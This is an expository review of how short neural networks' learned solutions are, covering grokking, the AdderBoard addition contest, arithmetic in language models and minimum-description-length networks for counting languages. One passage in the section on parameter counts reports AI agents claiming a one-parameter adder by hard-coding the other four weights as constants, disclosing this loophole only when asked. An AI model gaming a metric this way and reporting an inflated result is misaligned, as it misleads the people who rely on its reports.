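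A newer measure, from *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), is again computed from the weights. The method rounds the weights to binary numbers and puts the leading bit of every weight in one layer, the next bit in another, and so on. It then cuts each layer into 4 × 4 blocks and looks up each block in a table compiled by running trillions of tiny programs. Blocks that many programs produce count as simple, and repeats of a block add very little to the total. In a network learning arithmetic modulo 97, the estimated complexity stayed high until the loss on unseen pairs had fallen to zero, then dropped and continued to fall.

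| Measure | Random start | After memorising | Around generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size (DeMoss and colleagues) | low | at its peak | falls |
| Linear mapping number (Liu and colleagues) | low | high | falls beforehand, then levels off for addition |
| Block complexity (Bakhtiarifard and colleagues) | at its maximum | high | falls afterwards |
| Effective rank of the hidden layer's input weights (Mehendale and Chopra) | high | lower, from weight decay alone | falls fastest about 900 steps after 95% test accuracy |

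Methods disagree about how complex a network is at its random start because only some of them count the random weights. An untrained network's outputs are close to linear and its predictions are little better than guesses, so methods based on outputs or loss rate it as very simple. Methods that must describe the weights rate it as complex, because random digits can't be compressed. Training therefore simplifies the network from the beginning if the initial noise is counted, but first makes the network more complicated if that noise is ignored.

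One of Mehendale and Chopra's networks generalised without any such fall. They counted how many patterns of a weight matrix they had to keep for the outputs to stay within 10% of the original. In their transformers, this number dropped from between 27 and 53 per matrix to between 8 and 13. In the perceptron trained on squared error, it was 122 out of 128 both before generalisation and well after it. That network spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, so dropping patterns does not shorten its description, even though its hidden units had become regular waves. A count based on accuracy would have been misleading here. It fell from 110 to 65, but only because larger margins let the network lose more patterns before any answer changed.

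### Does compression cause the change?

DeMoss and colleagues regard the fall in complexity as the central mechanism of grokking. Two other papers also treat simplification as a cause. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that, after training accuracy reaches 100%, a vast number of neurons become inactive or pass their input through unchanged, and attributes grokking to this loss of structure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes an experiment that separates weight norm from spectral entropy and concludes that entropy is the immediate cause of the delay.

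Mehendale and Chopra tested whether low rank causes generalisation by limiting rank, the number of patterns a matrix can contain, from the start of training. If it did, networks should have generalised sooner. Limiting the hidden layer's input weights to 32 patterns, well above the 13 that the solution needs, left the average delay before generalisation about the same, and tighter limits made it longer. Limits on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 networks from generalising at all. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause".

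They limit the rank by writing a matrix as a product of two smaller ones, and they control for the effect of this change, which alone made the perceptron generalise seven to eight times sooner, even with no limit on rank. Without that control, low rank would have seemed to help. The experiment doesn't test whether a pressure toward small norm causes grokking, as Varma and colleagues argue, with lower rank as a by-product. That reading fits most of the evidence from transformers: training responds to norm, and on this task the solution with the smaller norm also happens to have a shorter description than a memorised table.

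### How short the final description is

DeMoss and colleagues also put their compressed sizes into a generalisation bound, a formula that limits the error on new inputs:

error on new pairs ≤ error on training pairs + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here K is the network's description length, n is the number of training pairs, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A bound of 1 or more is "vacuous", since no error rate can exceed 1. None of their networks was compressible enough to give a bound below 1.

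This gives a minimum for the compressed sizes. For addition, the number of training pairs, n, is about 2,554 (20% of 12,769). With no errors on those pairs, the bound is below 1 only if K + 2 log K + log(1/δ) is less than 2n = 5,108. At 95% confidence, K has to be below about 5,080 bits, so every compressed one-layer network was larger than that. For the 72-bit expression, the same formula guarantees an error of at most about 13%.

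The actual files were probably far larger than 5,080 bits. The one-layer networks have nearly the same dimensions as Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which takes up 7.23 million bits. Dividing that figure by the method's 30- to 40-fold gain gives roughly 180,000 to 240,000 bits, at least twice the size of the complete table of answers.

Like any compressed size, these figures are upper limits, and much of the surplus over 72 bits reflects the compressor rather than the information the network needs. The hidden layer's input matrix has 128 × 512 entries, and storing 13 patterns of that shape takes 13 × (128 + 512) = 8,320 numbers. Even at one bit per number, this matrix alone would exceed the 5,080-bit limit. A vacuous bound was therefore almost inevitable with this method, even for a network that had learned the rule perfectly. The waves in the weights do little to reduce the compressed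 size, because bzip2 shortens repeated sequences, and a rounded wave over a prime number of steps contains few of them.

Redundancy also lengthens the description. Reordering the 512 hidden units doesn't change the output, but a file that lists their weights specifies one order. If all the units differ, this takes log₂(512!) ≈ 3,875 bits, more than 50 times the length of the expression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) extends the minimum description length principle to networks with this kind of redundancy. The larger the region of weights that work almost equally well, the less precisely a code has to specify any one of them.

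Noise left over from random initialization matters less in networks with strong weight decay, because the decay shrinks the initial weights, which would otherwise persist throughout training. Mehendale and Chopra use the same learning rate and weight decay as DeMoss and colleagues. With these settings, weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step, so the initial values shrink to 2% of their size by step 4,000 and practically vanish by step 25,000.

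The prequential code of Yang and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it does not encode the weights. They tested it on image classification, where the number of bits it assigns to the model closely tracked the gap between training and test error. For modular addition, the critical size gives a rough estimate of that number. A network trained on fewer than about 1,500 pairs memorises them and does no better than chance on the next block of answers, so each of those answers takes at least 6.82 bits to encode. Once the network generalises, further answers need almost no bits. The model's share would then be around 10,000 bits. This is close to the 14,000 bits needed to describe the hidden units as waves and perhaps a twentieth of the compressed file, but still well over a hundred times the length of the expression.

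## Ten-digit addition: hand-built and trained transformers compared

The researchers who trained the modular-addition networks fixed their sizes in advance, which accounts for much of the excess over a hand-built network. In 2026 the AdderBoard contest rewarded people for making trained networks as small as possible. Its organizer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, asks for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. The network must be autoregressive, writing one digit at a time and reading each digit back as input before writing the next. It must get at least 99% of 10,000 held-out random sums exactly right, and the code around it may not do any of the adding.

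AdderBoard scores each entry by its number of distinct parameters. A weight used in several places counts once, and fixed sinusoidal positional encodings don't count. The leaderboard has separate lists for weights found by a general-purpose training method and weights set by hand.

### The records

The contest grew out of a trial of two AI coding agents. Papailiopoulos gave Claude Code and Codex the same prompt, to train the smallest transformer that met the threshold. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Other entrants reduced the smallest trained model to 62 parameters. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) then reported a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,000 random sums and ten extra edge cases right.

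The hand-built networks on the board range from 197 parameters down to 10. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026) reports a hand-built network with 5 parameters and the same perfect score. An AI agent designed it from the rules of the task in eight minutes for $1.05. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 parameters under strict counting, or a disputed 6.

### How five parameters can add

The five-parameter network starts with the lowest digit, as in addition on paper. Its input is the ten digits of the first number, a 0, the ten digits of the second number and another 0, followed by the answer digits as they appear. Digits in the same column are always 11 places apart. The position signal repeats every 11 places, so an attention head can find a column by its signal. One head averages the two digits of the current column. The other attends to the previous column, including the answer digit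 already written there.

The second head detects carries. Let s be the sum of the previous column's two input digits and o its answer digit. If that column produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if the column also received one. If it produced no carry, s − o is 0, or −1 if it received one. A steep threshold between these two groups turns the difference into a carry of 1 or 0. The network needs only the previous column because that column's answer digit already includes any carry into it.

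To choose each digit of the answer, the network places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle in steps of 36°. If t is the sum of the current column including the carry, candidate k scores cos(36° × (t − k)). For 27 + 48, the units add up to 15, or one and a half turns, which lands on 5. In the next column, the units sum minus the units digit of the answer (s − o) is 15 − 5 = 10, so there is a carry, and 2 + 4 + 1 lands on 7.

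This is the clock method from modular addition, with a modulus of 10 and a single frequency. The correct digit scores 1 − cos 36° = 0.19 higher than the next-best digit, compared with 0.0015 for one frequency modulo 113, so there is little need for more frequencies. The five parameters are the 36-degree step, the sharpness of the attention, the steepness and position of the carry threshold, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of two digits into their sum.

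### Short solutions that are hard to train

By contrast, an earlier hand-built network with 36 parameters, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, keeps the whole sum in one number and writes the highest digit first. It uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With the right slope, each step back divides the attention weight by ten, which supplies the powers of ten needed to scale the digits. A second layer adds up the scaled digits and subtracts the answer digits already written. If 753 remains and the hundreds digit is next, the network compares 7.53 with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The closest is 7.5, so it writes 7.

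The sum can have 11 decimal digits, but a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 7, so the network needs 64-bit arithmetic. According to the post, a transformer probably could not feasibly learn this solution, because its very large output scores would make training unstable and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision.

*181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* describes a similar obstacle. It sketches an adder that replaces attention with a sliding window over three neighbouring columns, weighted 1, 0.1 and 0.01. About ten parameters should be enough in theory, but the post reports that training has difficulty reaching weights of such different sizes. The post gives this adder an expected accuracy of 99.5%, but a count of carries suggests that this is the rate for a single digit. The window misses a carry that has passed through two columns adding up to 9. This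 affects at least one column in nearly 4% of random pairs, so about 96% of whole sums would be right, which is below the contest's threshold.

### What the trained network does differently

Zarechnev's 57-parameter network has one layer, one attention head and two hidden units. Its head also finds digits by position alone, and the network picks the answer by comparing its result with the representations of the ten digits. Those representations lie on a circle too, but Zarechnev imposed this, and training chose only the radius, the starting angle and the step between digits. Training set the step to 7.7 degrees, so the digits cover an arc of 69.3 degrees. A sum of 15 therefore does not automatically fall at the same point as 5, as it would with a step of 36 degrees.

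*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the network's 67-parameter predecessor, explains how such an arc is used. The attention head averages the two digits' points, and the height of the average increases with the digits' sum. The two hidden units then push in opposite directions to detect whether the sum has reached ten. In Zarechnev's tests, networks with one hidden unit got only 60% of the digits right.

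A short arc also avoids the weakness of the pizza networks, in which the average of two points could land near the centre of the circle. On an arc of 69.3 degrees, that average is at least 82% as far from the centre as the digits are.

Zarechnev's report is inconsistent about how the networks handle carries. It first says that a one-layer network cannot pass carries through its earlier answer digits and must work them out by looking ahead at the input digits. But the hand-built five-parameter network does pass carries through its answer digits, and Zarechnev later writes that the trained network adopted the same method when it was forced to reuse weights. If the later statement is right, removing ten parameters from the 67-parameter network changed its algorithm and made it more like the hand-built network's.

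### Carries, seeds and what the test can detect

Random examples rarely contain long carries. A column's two digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. A carry that starts in the units and runs through the other nine columns therefore occurs in about one in 2.2 billion random sums.

Zarechnev's most effective change to training was to deliberately include many carry-heavy examples. They made up 80% of the examples early in training, and for the 57-parameter network this share fell steadily to zero well before the end. The numbers also started short and grew longer. An earlier schedule had used 30% and removed the carry-heavy examples whenever accuracy rose above a threshold. Accuracy then dropped, the examples were added back, and the cycle repeated.

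About one run in ten generalised at 75 parameters under the old schedule, and three out of three did at 74 parameters under the new one. If the success rate had still been 10%, the chance of three successes in a row would have been one in a thousand, so the new schedule very probably helped. But Zarechnev's figure of "100%" rests on only those three runs, which are also compatible with a true rate of about 40%. The project's code page for the 57-parameter network, evindor's *MicroAdder*, lists a single random seed, 777, and no success rate. Training can therefore find this solution from at least one starting point, with examples chosen to teach the hard part, but how often it would do so is largely unknown.

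The test is also a weak check on rare errors. Among 10,000 random sums, about three contain a carry that passes through four or more further columns. The ten edge cases include the longest carries, but they cannot cover many combinations of digits. A perfect score on the random sums limits the error rate to about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 3 × 10¹⁶ errors among the 10²⁰ possible pairs. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) argues more generally that examples are a poor way to certify a network that is even slightly larger than necessary.

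The arithmetic of s − o shows that the five-parameter network adds every pair correctly, apart from small imprecisions in the attention and the threshold. No such argument exists for the 57-parameter network, so it may compute a slightly different function from addition, in which case the two networks differ in function as well as length.

### What the ratio measures

Zarechnev compared the 57-parameter trained network with hand-built networks of 36 to 40 parameters and calculated a ratio of 1.43, attributing the gap to SGD having to find the solution without being given it in advance. The ratio has since grown because people and AI agents have found smaller hand-built networks.

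| Hand-built network | Parameters | 57 divided by this number |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of Zarechnev's range | 40 | 1.43 |
| Running sum in one number | 36 | 1.58 |
| Smallest on the board's list | 10 | 5.7 |
| Ganesan's network | 5 | 11.4 |

The trained network is the same in every row, so the ratio close to 1 in March 2026 was not evidence that training had come close to the shortest solution. The ratio of 11.4 may also grow.

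The numerator depends just as much on human effort, because gradient descent changes the values of parameters but never their number. Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter design and reached 57 in twelve steps, with Claude as a named co-author. The last step used one matrix of ten weights for three purposes: preparing the digits for attention, carrying the hidden units' output back into the network, and helping to score the answers. Many other entrants also used AI coding agents, and most of the small trained entries rely on similar weight sharing. By contrast, *Certification from Examples* trained transformers with about 205,000 parameters just to check sums of binary numbers with 8 to 12 digits. The contest therefore shows how small a network people can still train successfully, but not whether training would find a short solution inside a large network.

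The trained weights give mixed evidence on that question. When the design allowed the digits to lie on an ellipse, its two axes came out within 0.5% of each other, so Zarechnev replaced it with a circle and saved a parameter. One row of the attention weights shrank to almost zero, and he removed it. In these cases training had already found a simpler solution than the design required. But two matrices that Zarechnev later merged had shown no resemblance before the merger, with a similarity of −0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. And when the network was one dimension wider, training found a solution with a longer description, in which the three normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between operations, learned different weights. Forcing them to share a single set cut accuracy to 61.5%, while at the smaller width the three sets became identical without being forced to.

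### Parameters are not bits

A network with fewer parameters can take up more bits if its parameters are stored at higher precision. The 36 parameters of the running-sum network take up 2,304 bits at 64 bits each, while the 57 trained parameters take up 1,824 bits at 32 bits each. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that unlimited precision can also greatly increase what a transformer can compute, while a fixed number of bits prevents it from spreading attention evenly over ever longer inputs.

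These bit counts still understate the gap between the hand-built and trained networks, because hand-set weights are often round numbers. Ganesan's five values are 2π/10, 60, 30, 2 and 1.5 times the first, which can be written in about 20 characters, or 160 bits. Trained weights have no such short form, although rounding them would save some bits. The contest gives no credit for short forms or rounding.

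The parameter count also depends on the counting convention. *Building a Minimal Transformer* reports 95 parameters for the same network if every non-zero weight counts, and 36 if weights that only copy a value are excluded. It suggests that reusing embeddings, using other position schemes and loosening the rules could reduce the count to about 12. The accompanying code, *TinyAdder*, includes a 9-parameter version, which it describes as stretching the rules.

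Writing weights into the code as constants can also lower the parameter count. When Ganesan's system tried to improve on five parameters, the AI agents reported a network with one. They had hard-coded the other four weights, and they pointed out this loophole when asked about risks for a reviewer. The network still needed all five numbers, so its description was no shorter, and Ganesan restored the count to five.

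Zarechnev's network also has ten uncounted constants: four numbers that define its position signal and six zeros. A sister contest has a stricter rule that counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. Under that rule, the network's count would rise to 67 if the program stored all ten constants in a form that counts.

Weight sharing usually does shorten the description. Reusing one matrix for a third job removed ten numbers, or 320 bits at 32 bits each, and the instruction to reuse it can be as short as a dozen characters, or about 100 bits. But sharing also moves more of the solution into the design of the network, which the contest doesn't measure. The 57 weights take up 228 bytes, which is less than the code needed to define even a very small transformer but far more than the three bytes of the Python expression a+b.

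## Arithmetic learned as many partial rules

Networks trained on modular or ten-digit addition follow procedures that can be written in a few lines. Most of their extra length over the shortest description comes from the weights that carry out those procedures. In other arithmetic tasks, the procedure itself is longer than the textbook one, because the network combines many rules that each cover only some inputs.

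### Greatest common divisors

Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger with its remainder on division by the smaller, until the remainder is 0. The Python loop `while b:a,b=b,a%b` does this in 17 characters, or 136 bits.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million, written in various bases. The transformers learned a different method from Euclid's. In base 2, the network behaves as if it counted the 0s at the end of each number, took the smaller count z and answered 2^z. This gives the right answer for 8 and 12, which are 1000 and 1100 in binary and have a GCD of 4. For 14 and 7, Euclid's method divides 14 by 7, gets remainder 0 and correctly returns 7. The network answers 1, because 7 is 111 in binary, which has no final 0, so z is 0.

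In every base, the network gave the GCD as the largest number on a learned list that divides both inputs. At first the list contained only products of the base's prime factors, because a number's last digits show whether such products divide it. In base 10 the list had 13 entries up to 100, such as 4, 25 and 40. The network still got 84.7% of random pairs right, because most pairs have a small GCD and 61% have a GCD of 1. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

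The base-2 shortcut, `(a|b)&-(a|b)`, is only 12 characters long, which is shorter than Euclid's method. It gives the largest power of 2 that divides both numbers, but not the odd part of the GCD, which takes about 1.3 bits per random pair to encode. A learner that minimised description length would therefore switch to Euclid's method after about 30 pairs, whereas Charton's networks trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

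With longer training and more examples of small numbers and large GCDs, the networks added other primes to the list, roughly in order of size. The best ones got 91 of the GCDs from 1 to 100 right and missed only the nine primes from 59 up. Charton compares this process to a sieve and expects it to reach every GCD eventually. But covering all pairs up to a million would take a separate test for each of 78,498 primes, while Euclid's loop is 17 characters long for any range. The loop is probably hard to learn partly because it can need 28 divisions in a row for numbers of this size, and a four-layer network has only a few steps to do them.

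### Addition inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic from the sums in the text they are trained to continue. Most of the models below process each number, up to 361 or higher, as a single symbol, so they don't receive its separate digits and must produce the entire answer at once.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one problem into a run on another and measures how the answer changes. Llama3-8B retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when they kept only the parts they had identified and replaced everything else with average values. In the later layers, keeping 200 neurons per layer was enough.

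Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

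Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They concluded that the models add by rotating these circles, which is called the clock method. In GPT-J, patching in a fitted helix for the first number had up to 86% of the effect of patching in the model's own representation. They also modeled 4,587 of its neurons, 1% of the total, as sums of waves, and these fits achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the models may also use other methods.

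In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's neurons and followed which of its units, called features, influenced the answer. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. In a journal citation whose year also depends on 6 + 9, replacing the features for that sum with those for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This evidence comes from individual prompts, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

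### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 and responds only near its peaks detects even numbers. Similarly, a wave of period 10 can pick out a last digit, and a slow wave can pick out a range. The same neuron can therefore be described as a rule in one account and as part of a helix in the other. Claude's two paths, one for approximate size and one for the last digit, also fit this picture.

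The accounts differ on whether a single formula organises the neurons. The 75% figure is consistent with the waves describing some neurons badly, so the clock is probably not the whole mechanism.

Neither account gives a short description at the level of neurons. The wave fits use up to 27 numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 in all, which is about 12 for each of the 10,000 sums. For the bag of heuristics, suppose each of 3,200 neurons needs 20 bits to define its rule, enough for two numbers up to 1,000. The rules for addition then take about 64,000 bits, compared with 5 million for a table of all sums up to 1,000 and 24 for the expression a+b. By this rough count, the rules are about 80 times shorter than the table and over 2,500 times longer than the expression, though the count ignores the strength of each rule.

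### Multiplication and the missing signal

The rule for long multiplication is also short. If the digits of both factors are numbered from the right, starting at 0, the total for column k is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of that total goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the products in the three columns add up to 8, 10 and 3. The second column leaves 0 and carries 1 to the third, making it 4, so the answer is 408.

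Bai, Pres and colleagues (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025) and Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, 2026) trained transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

| Study | Network and training | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 layers, answers only | about 1% |
| | 12 layers, answers only | about 1% |
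| | 2 layers, written steps gradually removed | 100% |
| | 2 layers, answers and column totals | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers, digits run together | 1% |
| | 6 layers, a space between digits | 78% to 89% |

The networks that Bai and colleagues trained on answers alone learned the answer's three lowest digits and its highest digit, but never the four in between. Each of those four depends on at least ten of the sixteen digit products. The two-layer network reached 100% accuracy with a different training signal, so its capacity was not the obstacle.

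In one successful variant, the training examples initially included the partial products, which the researchers removed in stages until only the answer was left. The trained network's first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier positions, and its second layer collects the ones needed for each column. In the other variant, an extra loss term trained the network to predict each column's total, including the carry. A line of code can specify that total, so whether training found the method depended on a very small amount of added information.

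The spaces that Satariyan and colleagues added contain no information about the numbers. The researchers suggest that a space helps because it gives the network a position just before each answer digit that has no other use. The network stores the carry there as an angle on a ring. When the researchers copied this state between problems with different carries, the fourth digit from the right changed by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases. The test cannot distinguish the carry from the full column total, and the comparison without spaces used only one run. Still, this network's method is much closer to the textbook one than to a bag of heuristics. The researchers don't think this contradicts the evidence of heuristics in language models, because those models did not train on a format that gives the carry its own position.

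Other work suggests that networks partly treat each answer digit as a separate problem. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learn addition from the highest digit down and multiplication by a single digit from both ends inward. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also found that transformers learn the digits of such products semi-independently. The textbook method uses one rule for every column, so we might expect a network that had found it to master all columns together. The uneven order is only indirect evidence of separate rules, because a network with one shared rule could also take longer to master columns with harder carries.

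### One pass and shared weights

A loop keeps a program short because the same code runs many times. An ordinary transformer that answers in one pass needs new weights for each successive step, so a loop that takes little code can require many layers. Partial rules, however, can run in parallel in a few layers.

The way neurons combine inputs also favours partial rules. Suppose a neuron adds a contribution from each of two numbers and responds when the total is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the totals for those two pairs use the same four contributions and so add up to the same positive amount. A single neuron of this kind therefore cannot detect a sum of exactly 5, and the network needs intermediate rules.

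But a single pass does not by itself require many rules. A network could represent each number by its size alone, add the two sizes, and score the candidate answers as the small ReLU network for modular addition does. For numbers up to 99, this takes 498 weights. It also requires high precision, because an error of half a unit in 198, or 0.25%, changes the answer. On a circle of period 10, the last digit stays correct with errors of up to 5% of a turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark report preliminary evidence that GPT-J's number line is too noisy for accurate addition. The extra circles lengthen the description but make the answer more robust, much as extra frequencies do in modular addition.

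For a network that performs many tasks, the relevant length is that of all its solutions together, with any part that several tasks share counted once. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a shared part in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12. The same 28 neurons in one layer help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers patched the internal result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Steering the model through the circles required signals ten times their natural size, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism.

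This procedure is longer than addition modulo 12 if the model only has to handle months. If the model already has an adder, the procedure may add less to its description length than a separate modulo-12 adder would, because only the conversions are new. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, attributes the reuse to the limited number of parameters. That is plausible, but the patching experiments show only that the model reuses the adder, not why. Lindsey and colleagues found similar reuse in Claude, where the feature for 6 + 9 is also active in astronomical tables and columns of costs. However, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation.

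The weak point is converting the sum back to a month. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues found that the model often has the right sum even when it names the wrong month. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it can reach 30 but fail to convert that to June. A remainder operation would work the same way for every sum, so the decline suggests that the model has learned many separate conversions, and learned those for small sums best. Fine-tuning on month questions sharpened the base-10 circles that the model already had, so even training on this one task built on the shared adder.

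## Counting and bracket languages: exact networks that training abandons

On the arithmetic tasks, researchers trained a network and then looked for the procedure inside it. With formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, they can also start training from a network that already solves the task exactly and check whether training preserves that solution.

### A counter and a stack

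The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab and aaabbb. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability to each possible next symbol, including an end marker. In the experiments below, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by the first b with probability 0.3. After the first b, the rest of the string is determined. An exact solution that works for every n adds 1 to a counter for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and predicts the end when the counter returns to 0.

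Dyck-1, the language of well-matched brackets of one kind, also needs only a counter. Dyck-2 has two kinds of brackets, so the network needs a stack to remember which kind to close next. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a network that keeps the whole stack in one number. For each opening bracket, the network multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2 if the bracket is round or 1 if it is square. The remainder after dividing by 3 shows which kind to close next. For each closing bracket, the network divides the number by 3 and drops the remainder.

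Like parity, these languages have no longest string, so a perfect test score does not prove that a network has learned the exact rule.

### A network's length in bits

Lan and colleagues describe a network as a list of units, each with its activation function, bias and connections. They write every weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, because k 1s and a 0 come before the digits to mark their length. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses the same code for weights and compares 0.1, or 1/10, with 0.02234, or 1117/50,000. By the formula above, the first takes 13 bits and the second takes 57, although it is the smaller number.

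With this code, a computer can calculate the minimum description length sum, L(H) + L(D|H), for any network. Lan and colleagues minimised it by evolutionary search, which keeps a large population of networks, randomly changes their units, connections and weights, and discards those with larger sums. From 500 example strings, the search found an exact network for aⁿbⁿ with a single hidden unit.

That unit is the counter. At each step it adds 2 if the symbol is an a, then subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. While the network reads a's, the scores are 7/3 for a and 1 for b, which scale to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After the last b, both scores are zero, so the end marker's constant score of about 0.0000003 scales to a probability of 1. Lan and colleagues proved that the network's probabilities are right to within one in a million for every n.

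The same search found a network for binary addition from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. One unit stores the carry, and the network is proven correct for numbers of any length. The researchers also trained 84 configurations of conventional recurrent networks, three times each, and none reached 100% accuracy on any of these tasks.

### A trained counter that fails at 73

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether conventional training could have found an exact solution. They hand-built an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps, adds and outputs. It has three memory cells, and its weights, as large as 254, hold the gates almost fully open or closed. The network was correct for every n from 1 to 1,500, and its construction works for any n.

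They then trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size, varying the amount of data, the random initialisation, the regularisation and the stopping rule. The network with the lowest validation loss was trained on strings with n no higher than 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. One of its memory cells had become an inexact counter that drifted slightly below zero.

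Small errors in a counter add up quickly. If a counter keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, then after 32 a's and 32 b's it stands at −0.99 instead of 0. Fewer than one training string in 50,000 is that long, so the error hardly changes the loss. At n = 73, the proportion is about one in 200 billion.

Short tests can also miss such errors. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported scores of 99.98% to 100% on Dyck-1 strings of up to 100 symbols and concluded that LSTMs can count without limit. Those strings are shorter than a string with n = 73, which has 146 symbols. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) found that trained LSTMs rarely hold their gates fully open or closed, which exact counting requires. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023), El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde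 proved necessary and sufficient conditions for exact counting in the simplest linear recurrent network, but networks trained in the standard way generally did not meet them.

### What each objective selects

Abudy and colleagues put an exact network into the starting population of an evolutionary search and ran the search under four objectives. Each included the fit to 500 training strings. One added the network's length in bits, one added L1 (the sum of the absolute weights), and one added L2 (the sum of the squared weights, the penalty behind weight decay). The fourth had no penalty, only a cap on length at three times that of the exact network. The results for aⁿbⁿ were as follows.

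| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total | L2 penalty | Excess cost on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 | 15.0 | 0.0% |
| Selected under MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 15.0 | 0.1% |
| Selected under L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 | 10.5 | 0.2% |
| Selected under L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 2.9 | 11.4% |
| Selected with no penalty | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 110.8 | 13.0% |

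The network selected under L2 takes 461 more bits to describe and saves 17 bits on the data. Those 17 bits come from chance patterns in the sample, and the network does worse on test strings. It assigned zero probability to a symbol that does occur, which would have made the encoding of the data infinitely long if the researchers had not replaced zeros with a tiny number.

L2 depends only on the size of the weights, so it does not include the 461 bits. The squares of the exact network's weights (2, −3, 1 and 1) add up to 15, while the selected network's add up to 2.9, so the selected network is five times simpler by this measure. Neither L1 nor L2 penalises extra digits in a weight or additional units. L2 can even favour a longer description, because splitting a weight of 2 into two parallel weights of 1 halves the penalty. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and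 Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives the extreme case of a network that stores all of *War and Peace* in the decimal places of one small weight. Musat's proven link between weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem by fixing the precision.

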